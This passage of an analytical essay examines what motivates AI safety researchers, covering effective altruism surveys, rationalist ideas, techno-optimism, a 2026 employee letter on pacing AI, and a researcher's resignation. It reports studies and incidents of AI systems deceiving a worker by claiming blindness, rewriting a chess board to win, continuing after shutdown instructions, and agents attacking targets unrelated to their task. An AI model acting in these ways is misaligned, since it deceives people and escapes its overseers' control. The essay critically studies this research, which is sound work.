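The gap could partly reflect gender, since men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists and by almost nine to one among the researchers. But gender can't explain all of it. Even if every woman in the effective altruist sample was progressive, 70% of the men must have been too for the total to reach 80%. A group with the same rates among men and women, but nine men for every woman, would be 73% progressive, well above the researchers' 55%.

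Forlini reports that 70% of respondents to the movement's own survey, also from 2024, leaned left and 68.8% were men. If 70% is the better figure, the political gap falls to about 15 points, though the surveys may have asked the question differently. Political labels are also only a rough guide to moral principles, since two progressives can disagree about whether future generations count as much as the living.

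AE Studio also found that effective altruists overestimated how much their movement cared about AI risk and existential risk. They rated global health, animal welfare and the study of which causes deserve support as the most promising areas, but expected other effective altruists to put AI risk and existential risk at the top. On a five-point scale, they predicted an average rating of 4.43 for these risks, and the actual average was 3.84. AE Studio's explanation was that large donors cared more about existential risk than ordinary members did, and that members had mistaken the donors' priorities for everyone's. If members overestimate how much the movement cares about AI, outsiders probably do too.

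The survey is much less informative about why people worried about AI. AE Studio did not ask the effective altruists whether they had a near or a distant catastrophe in mind.

### What recruiting through forums does to a survey

AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Both the posts and the donations appeal most to people already in these communities. The employers that respondents chose to disclose included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, METR and Redwood Research, but not Google DeepMind, any government institute or any organisation in China.

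This kind of recruitment can have a large effect. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers, 400 of whom have ties to effective altruism. If 20% of those 400 answer a survey and 10% of the other 600 do, 80 respondents will have ties and 60 will not. The survey would then find ties among 57% of respondents, compared with 40% of the whole field.

In general, if the true share is *p* and affiliated people are *r* times as likely to answer, the survey will show a share of *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*):

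| True share with EA ties | Equally likely to answer | Twice as likely | Three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 43% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 82% |

A larger sample wouldn't correct for any difference in how likely affiliated and unaffiliated people are to respond. If ten times as many people answered in the same proportions, the result would still be 57%. An analyst could give less weight to affiliated respondents, but would need to know their true share of the field, and nobody has taken a census of it. A survey result of 57% is compatible with a true share of 57%, 40% or 31%, depending on whether affiliated people are equally, twice or three times as likely to respond as others.

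The same error carries over to questions about values. Suppose 80% of affiliated researchers and 30% of the others work mainly for the sake of future generations. In the imaginary field, that is 500 of the 1,000 people, or 50%. Among the survey's respondents, it is 64 of the 80 affiliated researchers and 18 of the 60 others, or 59% in total. A reader of the survey would conclude that most of the field is longtermist when it is evenly split.

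A reader objected that AE Studio's respondents were probably junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. This reasonably answers the concern about seniority, but it doesn't address the absence of researchers who never visit the forums. That bias may strengthen the political comparison, however, because the two groups differed even though recruiting them from the same places should have made them look more alike than they are.

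Future surveys could instead undercount effective altruists, because since September 2026 American researchers who hope for government work have had a reason not to identify themselves as such to strangers.

### Evidence from outside the forums

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research non-profit FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose people who were senior, easy to reach, and varied in opinion and background. All of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available.

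The interviewer found more disagreement than expected. Seven people at least partly accepted the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Others emphasised extreme inequality, instability or the collapse of institutions. These are beliefs about what could go wrong. The standard questions covered what would happen, what to do and what mistakes the field had made, but not why people had joined it.

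A couple of participants brought up motives anyway. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said that people had developed longtermism so that AI safety could come out as the most important cause. If she is right, the worry about AI came before the philosophy used to justify it, which reverses the usual account. She also accused people in the field of persuading themselves that the best way to save the world was the work they already found fun. Richard Ngo, another participant, said that outsiders find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when these lead to the same behaviour as seeking power would. Both were giving opinions about other people, which is weaker evidence than accounts of their own reasons.

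For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Only 9.3% of the respondents, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field took part. The averages he reports for them are all multiples of one-seventh, however, so it seems that only seven answered the questions about their beliefs.

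The seven safety researchers in Field's survey differed sharply from other AI experts about risk. On a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 when asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The question most closely related to values asked whether some AI systems have, or could someday have, a welfare of their own that we should care about. Safety researchers averaged 4.29 and academics 3.29. This difference is not good evidence of influence from effective altruism, despite that movement's concern for animals. If two of the seven had answered "disagree" instead of "strongly agree", their average would have dropped to about 3.4. The statement also drew agreement from 57% of all respondents, most of whom were not safety researchers. Field reports nothing about respondents' ties to effective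 altruism or why they chose their work, so his survey can't confirm or refute the claim that the two fields are the same.

### What the money can show

Funding is easier to trace than motives. Transformer attributes at least $205 million in funding to Coefficient Giving. Scribner mentions a reported $30 million donation from the same funder to OpenAI in 2017. According to The Stanford Review, the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy received $17.9 million from the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who later went to prison for fraud.

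Sums like these determine which work can go ahead. Many of the field's non-profits would probably not exist without them, and researchers whose ideas the donors disliked would have had to find other jobs. This can give a field a common outlook even if no grant changes anyone's mind, because the people who disagreed are no longer there. Funding is therefore some evidence about the makeup of the non-profit part of the field, but poor evidence about any one recipient.

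The collapse of Bankman-Fried's company in November 2022 offers only weak evidence of how much effective altruist money mattered to researchers. The Future Fund closed, and if researchers had been in the field mainly for its grants, many should have left. Ahmed and her colleagues wrote afterwards that the community was "still going strong". But other donors from the movement were still funding the field, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which gave people a new reason to enter.

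Many AI safety researchers no longer depend on grants. The large AI companies pay their own safety staff, and staff at the British and Korean institutes are on public salaries. The companies aren't entirely separate from effective altruism. Yáñez-Richards notes that donors from the movement helped finance Anthropic early on and that many of its founders had ties to the movement. But an engineer who joined in 2026 doesn't necessarily share the early investors' beliefs.

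Training programmes could provide much better evidence, because they meet people just as they enter the field. MATS has compared the research interests of 719 applicants to its 2024 and 2024–25 programmes by gender. The applicants interested in looking inside models were the most heavily male group, and those interested in AI governance were the most heavily female. MATS thought this might reflect what men and women had studied. The comparison covers what applicants wanted to work on, but not their reasons. If a programme asked its fellows for their reasons when they arrived and again two years later, it could find out whether newcomers bring their values with them or pick them up from people already in the field.

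## The rationalist community and the value of accurate belief

Rationalists were writing about the dangers of AI before anyone called themselves an effective altruist, so effective altruism can't have been their original motivation. Rationalists mainly share ideas about how to think, and it isn't obvious that these are values in Haas's sense.

### What rationalists try to do

Yudkowsky set out most of these ideas in the essay *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* (2006) and in a long series of blog posts known as the Sequences. Both are still widely read in the community. In a survey of LessWrong users at the end of 2024, 41% said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

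One aim of rationalists is to be well calibrated, which means that the things they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who knows nothing about horses and gives each of ten runners a 10% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help anyone pick the winner. Rationalists practise by assigning probabilities to their beliefs and checking the results, and they often ask each other for a "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

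Rationalists also try to change their minds when the evidence changes. In *Twelve Virtues*, Yudkowsky warns against believing welcome claims whenever the evidence allows it but unwelcome ones only when the evidence forces it. In an example from *The Bottom Line* (2007), one of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires a clever man to argue that it is in his. The man writes this conclusion at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with all the evidence in its favour. His arguments can't make the conclusion any more likely to be true, because he chose it before he looked at the evidence.

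Stating an unwelcome conclusion takes courage as well as good reasoning. In *Lonely Dissent* (2007), Yudkowsky compares being the first to disagree to wearing a clown suit to school, unlike teenage rebels who wear black and have each other for company. In the 2024 survey, 36% of those who answered said they were very comfortable speaking the truth against social pressure, but the survey's organiser didn't believe them.

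### How this led some of them to AI safety

Yudkowsky presents his own history as an example of changing one's mind. He founded his institute to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, because he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. In essays from 2008, he describes how he came to see this as a mistake that could have killed everyone. He decided that intelligence helps a mind reach its goals but doesn't ensure that those goals are good.

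*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, sets out their current position. Companies grow AI systems rather than design them, adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, and nobody chooses the drives that result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favored ancestors who found energy-rich food but produced people who also enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly unintended drives would take the resources people need to live, and nobody would survive to correct the mistake. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they want an international ban.

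Many AI safety researchers think this is far too confident. A person who says 99% can be well calibrated, if 99 in 100 of the claims she makes with that confidence come true. But nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, so readers can only judge the forecaster's record on other questions and the quality of the argument.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares also urges people who work on AI policy to be equally frank and tell officials what they really believe about the danger, not a milder version they expect to be better received.

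### How rationalists differ from effective altruists

Someone who didn't care whether humanity survived could estimate the odds of extinction carefully and do nothing about them. Yudkowsky addresses this problem in *Something to Protect* (2008). He considers a choice between saving 400 of 500 people for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving all 500. The gamble saves 450 people on average, but many readers dislike gambling with lives. He then asks them to imagine that their daughter is one of the 500, but they don't know which. Her chance of living is 80% under the first option and 90% under the second. The arithmetic is the same, but readers now have a reason to do it. Yudkowsky argues that people get good at reasoning because they value something else more.

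Unlike effective altruism, which aims at the good of everyone, counted impartially, rationalism doesn't prescribe a goal. As Yudkowsky uses the word, rationality is partly about achieving one's goals, whatever they are, so a rationalist who works on AI safety mainly to save her own children is not inconsistent. Yudkowsky appealed to this motive in *Time* in 2023, when he described the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she won't get the chance to grow up.

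Two hypothetical discoveries show how this mother differs from an effective altruist. If fighting malaria turned out to do more good per dollar than AI safety work, even counting everyone who might ever live, the effective altruist would have a reason to switch, but the mother wouldn't, because malaria isn't what threatens her daughter. If AI turned out to be harmless until the year 2300 and deadly after that, the mother could stop, but a longtermist would carry on.

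Yudkowsky is a less clear case than she is, because he also tells readers to multiply lives by probabilities and accept the answer, which is close to how effective altruists reason. Many rationalists agree with him. In the 2024 survey, 62% leaned towards consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. But consequentialists needn't be impartial, since they can judge results by how they affect the people they love.

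Of the 265 people who answered the same survey's question about membership, 26% considered themselves part of effective altruism, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no. In a survey of about 5,500 readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, only 12% called themselves effective altruists and 55% said they were not. Only 5% of the LessWrong users surveyed had found the forum through an effective altruism site, compared with 22% through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story.

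Another answer suggests that many of these people care about their own survival. About 30% had signed up for cryonics or said they would like to. Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Anyone who wants this has a personal reason to fear an AI that might kill everyone.

The survey had 279 respondents, down from more than 3,000 in 2016, and most weren't AI safety researchers. Sixty-two considered themselves part of the AI alignment community. The published totals are consistent with all or none of those 62 being effective altruists. The survey is good evidence that a person can be a rationalist without being an effective altruist, but it doesn't show how many AI safety researchers fit that description.

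### Is respect for evidence a principled belief?

Haas lists principled beliefs and notions of validity as separate elements, so a standard for weighing evidence doesn't automatically count as a shared value. Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, defines a value as a belief that something is desirable or should be the case. Epistemic values are signs of truth or knowledge, such as accurate prediction and internal coherence, while non-epistemic values include ethical and political ones.

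Calibration and readiness to change one's mind are epistemic values by this definition, and they fit Haas's notions of validity. But some people also regard seeking the truth as a duty. In *Why Truth? And...* (2006), Yudkowsky gives three motives for seeking it: curiosity, usefulness, and the feeling that it is noble. He is wary of the last because people can pick up bad habits of thought as moral duties, such as trying to suppress all emotion like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*.

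This sense of duty is a moral belief, but it gives a researcher a reason to think carefully about whatever subject she studies. It doesn't imply that human extinction would be bad or that she should help prevent it, so it is an incomplete reason for working on AI safety.

The two kinds of value are harder to separate in actual research. Dung discusses an argument by the philosopher Heather Douglas about "inductive risk", the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from limited evidence. A false alarm and a missed danger can do very different amounts of harm, and Douglas thinks scientists should consider this when deciding how much evidence to demand.

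For example, suppose a company tests whether a new model is hiding dangerous abilities. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *C* how bad it would be to hold back a harmless model, and *L* how bad it would be to release a dangerous one. Holding the model back is the better choice if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, if *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). If a researcher thinks *L* is nine times *C*, she should hold the model back whenever *p* is above 10%. If her colleague thinks *L* is 99 times *C*, his threshold is 1%. If both estimate from the tests that *p* is 5%, she will release the model and he won't, even though they agree about the evidence. They may disagree about how much harm a disaster would do, which is a factual question, or about how much that harm matters, which is a moral one.

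A rationalist could reply that both should report 5% and let the decision-maker weigh the consequences. That is good advice, but it doesn't remove every moral judgement from the research. Researchers must first choose which situations to test and what to count as deception, and these choices make one type of error more likely than the other. Dung adds that the word "aligned" mixes fact and value, because calling a system aligned implies that it behaves as it should. None of the experimental studies he discusses identifies an assumption as ethical in its abstract. However, he looked at only a handful of studies and says that it would take a full review to find out how common this is.

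Some philosophers doubt that epistemic and non-epistemic values can be separated at all, though Dung takes no side. If they are right, other values have been influencing the research all along, and it is more important to find out what those values are. Respect for evidence still wouldn't be a reason to prevent a catastrophe.

Speaking frankly about danger, by contrast, can be a matter of principle. Someone may think it wrong not to warn people about a risk they have no other way of learning about. Although that belief concerns the truth, it is about how to treat other people.

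### Chimpanzees, scheming and insularity

People who value accuracy can still share their friends' mistakes. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) worry that this has happened in research on "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her delighted trainers took this as a sign of real language. Herb Terrace also had high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him. Funders soon abandoned ape language research.

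Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the scheming studies. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, researchers reported that AI systems cheat when playing a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, when the system might have played badly.

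Some experiments lack a good comparison. If researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down, it sometimes carries on, which looks like a wish to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the first result would be evidence of confusion rather than a wish to survive.

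They think most AI safety researchers are genuinely concerned about the effects of powerful AI, and that this makes them prone to over-interpret signs of it. They add that a small set of overlapping authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers. Like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, these authors had a conclusion in mind before they ran the tests, but unlike him they were trying to find the truth, and most would presumably be relieved to be wrong.

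Summerfield and colleagues say that not all of their criticisms apply to every paper and that they take the risk seriously themselves. They wrote in July 2025 about the studies available then, so their paper doesn't settle what later systems do. There are also pressures in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

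Transformer criticizes AI safety researchers more broadly for being insular. Those in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often live with, date and work with one another, and some rarely publish where outsiders would read them. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. Language researchers at universities complain that newcomers who study the insides of models keep reinventing existing methods.

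Insularity also makes agreement less informative. If ten researchers separately conclude that AI is likely to escape human control, their agreement is fairly strong evidence, but if all ten got the idea from the same essay, their agreement may add little to the evidence in the essay itself. This is a particular problem for calibration, because someone who counts her friends' opinions as independent will become more confident than she should be.

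Researchers who publish outside journals have a reasonable defence. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some reviewers give the papers they are reviewing to ChatGPT. On LessWrong, authors can get detailed, frank criticism within days. When the ape-language paper appeared, a researcher who had helped start some of the work it criticised replied on the forum that he was glad to see it and agreed that future studies should be more rigorous.

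However, even quick criticism can miss mistakes when the critics share the author's assumptions. They may find an error in the tenth step of an argument and overlook one in the first. It is probably best to post results quickly and then have unsympathetic outsiders try to reproduce them, but few researchers now have their work checked this way.

The community's own surveys provide little evidence that membership makes people better forecasters. The organiser of the 2023 survey scored 80 people on about half a dozen of its questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The group averaged 0.213. Those who had read nearly all the Sequences averaged 0.212, and those with more than five years in the community averaged 0.202. With so few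 people and questions, these small differences could easily be due to chance. In the 2024 survey, respondents estimated the number of railway stations in Tokyo and gave themselves, on average, a 20% chance of being within a tenth of the right answer, but none of them was.

### Accuracy and frankness against the four checks

Almost every group of AI safety researchers seems to respect evidence, although many researchers never assign probabilities to their beliefs. Summerfield and his colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, for example, criticise research on AI scheming by appealing to standards that the people they criticise also accept.

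Respect for evidence does worse on the other checks. It can explain why someone noticed a danger, and why she would leave the field if the danger proved imaginary, but not why she wants to prevent it. It doesn't set the field apart either, because scientists in every discipline claim to respect evidence. And it gives only partial guidance when two goods conflict. A government can use good forecasting to estimate how many patients would die if it delayed a medical AI system and how far the delay would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but not to decide how many of those deaths would be worth accepting. Respect for evidence therefore belongs with Haas's notions of validity.

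Frankness about danger does better on motive and guidance. It can move someone to publish a warning that harms her career, and it guides an adviser when a softer message would win more influence. But it probably fails on extent. Soares wrote his essay because he thought too many people in AI policy were not saying what they believed, and some of them may have held back for moral reasons, expecting a milder warning to save more lives.

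## Researchers and laboratory staff who want advanced AI built

Many people who do safety work at AI companies hope to build something like a superintelligence, which Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to stop those companies from doing. They expect advanced AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, and they work on safety because a disaster would prevent those benefits. "Techno-optimist" here means someone with this motive.

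### Why an optimist would work on safety

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sets out this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He hopes they will transform physical and mental health, lift poor countries out of poverty and strengthen peace and good government. He focuses on the risks partly because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a good future.

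Amodei also explains in the essay why someone who wants new medicines might not spend her career developing them. He thinks market forces will produce many of AI's benefits whatever any one person does, but that the risks depend heavily on people's choices. If he is right, one more researcher can do more good by making a disaster less likely than by making the benefits arrive slightly sooner.

Amodei's reasons for wanting advanced AI built are partly personal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he started out as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up medical research.

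Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, holds a warier version of the view. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that technology has mostly been very good for people and that delaying it usually does a lot of harm, but he makes an exception for AI because it could create minds more capable than ours. He proposes "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. When defence is easy, a society doesn't have to choose between frequent disasters and an authority powerful enough to prevent them. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he also proposes an emergency measure that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if milder rules fail. Buterin isn't an AI safety researcher in the sense used here, but safety researchers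 who want the benefits of AI could also accept this emergency measure.

It can be hard to tell this outlook from effective altruism. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, discussed which charitable causes could do the most good on a car journey when they were doctoral students. Yet Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says she doesn't identify with the term, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. She said this in 2025, before the Trump administration's campaign gave her a political reason to.

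### Accelerationists

Accelerationists have similar hopes for AI but reject the fear. Texas Public Radio describes two overlapping groups. Effective accelerationists want rapid AI development to improve medicine, productivity and living standards, while the "tech right" also wants the United States to dominate the technology. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that people exaggerate the existential risks.

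In Haas's terms, Amodei and Andreessen may share a principled belief and differ in a causal one. Someone who thinks AI can't cause a catastrophe has no reason to spend a career preventing one. But the difference could also be moral. One way to find out would be to ask an accelerationist what he would do if he became convinced that the chance of human extinction was 10%. If he would slow down, he disagrees with safety researchers about the facts. Otherwise, he gives more weight to progress than they do, or less to survival.

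In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticises "doomerism", by which he means a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He also complains that accelerationists and safety advocates have both failed to give people something inspiring to fight for.

Both outlooks also exist within the same companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped found a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour AI regulation, while OpenAI's head of safety signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow AI down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, a leading proponent of acceleration, but reports that after his company's agents attacked Hugging Face, he said the world might have to pace AI development.

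### The July letter

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it. The blogger thezvi reproduces the short text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say that society may need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

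The only good the letter explicitly names is AI's benefits, since it presents buying time as a way "to realize AI's potential". It mentions a loss of control but not why that would be bad, so a signatory could be worried about human deaths, democracy or a delay to new medicines. thezvi thinks the letter was deliberately vague so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Soares objected strongly to the phrase about potential, replying that AI also has the potential to kill everyone and that this is much easier to bring about than, for example, a cure for ageing.

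Some signatories explained themselves separately, and they gave different reasons:

- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote about keeping humans in control and making decisions about the pace of AI democratically.
- Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that companies and countries must coordinate in order "to survive".
- Xerxes, of Google DeepMind, had chosen a career in alignment because highly capable AI could go very well or very badly for humanity.
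- An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy promised accelerationist followers to stand with them against death and disease, and to fight any pause that threatened to last forever.

Micah Carroll, another OpenAI signatory, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. He and viemccoy could sign the same letter because it asked only for the ability to slow down. The letter is therefore an incompletely theorized agreement, like the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, although a few signatories may have signed for the same reason.

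The signatures are also an uneven sample of company staff. In a first-day count that thezvi reproduces, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories with employees listed on LinkedIn. About one in ten Anthropic employees had signed (546 people), compared with about one in thirty at OpenAI (350) and about one in fifty at Google DeepMind (199).

Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Employees who didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily disagree with it, since many work in sales or other departments and some may never have seen it. Not all the signatories were safety researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing it probably carried little risk for their staff.

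### Amodei's change of mind

In September Amodei asked for a slowdown, although in 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

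He changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet's computing power. His hopes for medicine and prosperity stayed the same. His case shows that someone who values AI's benefits can move from opposing a slowdown to demanding one because his beliefs about AI's effects have changed, even if his values haven't.

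He also has reasons that have little to do with medicine. He says society must have a say in how people use the technology. He wants to slow down AI development only if China can't use the slowdown to overtake the United States and its allies, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

Amodei's November sequel still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts these beliefs rather than arguing for them. thezvi also takes up a question from another blogger, Scott Alexander, about whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that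 bound every country and company. A yes would mean his main objection to pausing is the practical problem of rivals, while a no would mean he thinks the benefits are worth some risk even when nobody else is racing.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years working at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wasn't a safety researcher; he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, drawing on his interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety.

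Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He accused them of acting irresponsibly, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon didn't call their safety work fake. He told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety so far, but expected competition to force companies to cut corners.

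According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said that many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but believed that someone less careful would build superintelligence if they didn't. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company shouldn't decide on in its internal chats. He hoped for agreements between American companies and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

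These statements appeal to the value of protecting people's lives and to the belief that a few companies have no right to take such a risk on everyone's behalf. That belief would be a reason to object even if the companies were fairly likely to succeed. Coxon can hold both values without opposing advanced AI forever, and the ban he had in mind was temporary.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company but replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

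Two people who agree about the danger can still make opposite choices. Suppose the chance of extinction is 12% if a careful person stays at her company and 13% if she leaves and someone less careful replaces her. She should stay if she judges acts only by their results, but leave if she thinks it wrong to help impose a 12% risk of death on people who never agreed to it. Coxon seems to have had this kind of moral objection. But he also told Mills that companies' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive, which suggests he doubted that staying would reduce the risk.

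### Never, later or now

Some people oppose ever building a superintelligence, others want to wait until it is safe, and others see each year of waiting as a loss. Someone can hold both of the last two views, since waiting may be worth the loss.

The choice between building now and waiting depends on what the extra time would achieve. Suppose a one-year delay loses one year of AI's benefits, including cures for people who will die in the meantime, but lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *d*. If the catastrophe would be as bad as losing *L* years of benefits, then, leaving aside other drawbacks, the delay is worthwhile if *d* > 1/*L*.

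For example, two researchers might agree that a year's delay would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%. The first counts only people alive today and puts *L* at 50, so she would need a reduction of more than 2 percentage points to wait, and she chooses to build now. The second also counts future generations and puts *L* at 10,000, so a reduction of more than 0.01 points is enough for him, and he chooses to wait. They disagree about the moral question of who counts. A third researcher also puts *L* at 50 but expects the delay to reduce the risk from 10% to 5%, so she chooses to wait. She disagrees with the first researcher only about the facts.

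Amodei changed his mind about a factual question of this kind. He thought *d* was close to zero in 2023 and large by 2026. Accelerationists who see no danger also think *d* is zero, because in their view there is no risk to reduce.

This calculation can't justify a permanent ban, because it only compares building now with building later. A supporter of a permanent ban needs to believe either that the risk will never fall far enough, which is a factual claim, or that even a safe superintelligence would be bad for people, which is a value judgment. Soares and Yudkowsky's current position rests mostly on a factual claim, since it depends on companies using anything like today's methods. Buterin raises the question of values when he asks whether people would want to live in a world where kind machines looked after them like pets. Politicians' statements can be harder to classify. Common Dreams'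 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence permanently, as calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". It is unclear whether he would still object if someone found a reliable way to control it.

### Salaries, shares and status

A cynic can explain the techno-optimists' views by self-interest alone. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Pollard expects many of its employees to become millionaires as they sell their shares. It suits them to believe that AI is dangerous enough for the world to need careful people like them, but not so dangerous that their company should stop. The belief also lets well-paid engineers feel they are helping to save humanity.

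One version of this objection is that the warnings are insincere. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics see talk of extinction as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Hubinger's statement is good evidence against this, because a company trying to advertise how powerful its products are would hardly announce that it had no plan for controlling them. Coxon also said that senior people express more fear in private than in the press, although his word is the only public evidence for this.

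In the other version, people are sincere but have talked themselves into a convenient belief. This version is harder to answer, and most of the usual replies fail. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, but thezvi worries that candidates may mention such practices to fit in.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In November he announced that it had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning the news came out, though some investors had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The delay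 may have been a real sacrifice, but outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up.

Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the company's stock market debut. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, which used an earlier share price, notes that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, adds that the value of the gifts will depend on the share price. If the founders keep the promise, they will still have about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each on average. Giving away so much would be strong evidence that they care about more than money. But it wouldn't show that they judge the risks impartially, because a founder who plans to spend her shares on curing malaria has another reason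 to believe the company should carry on.

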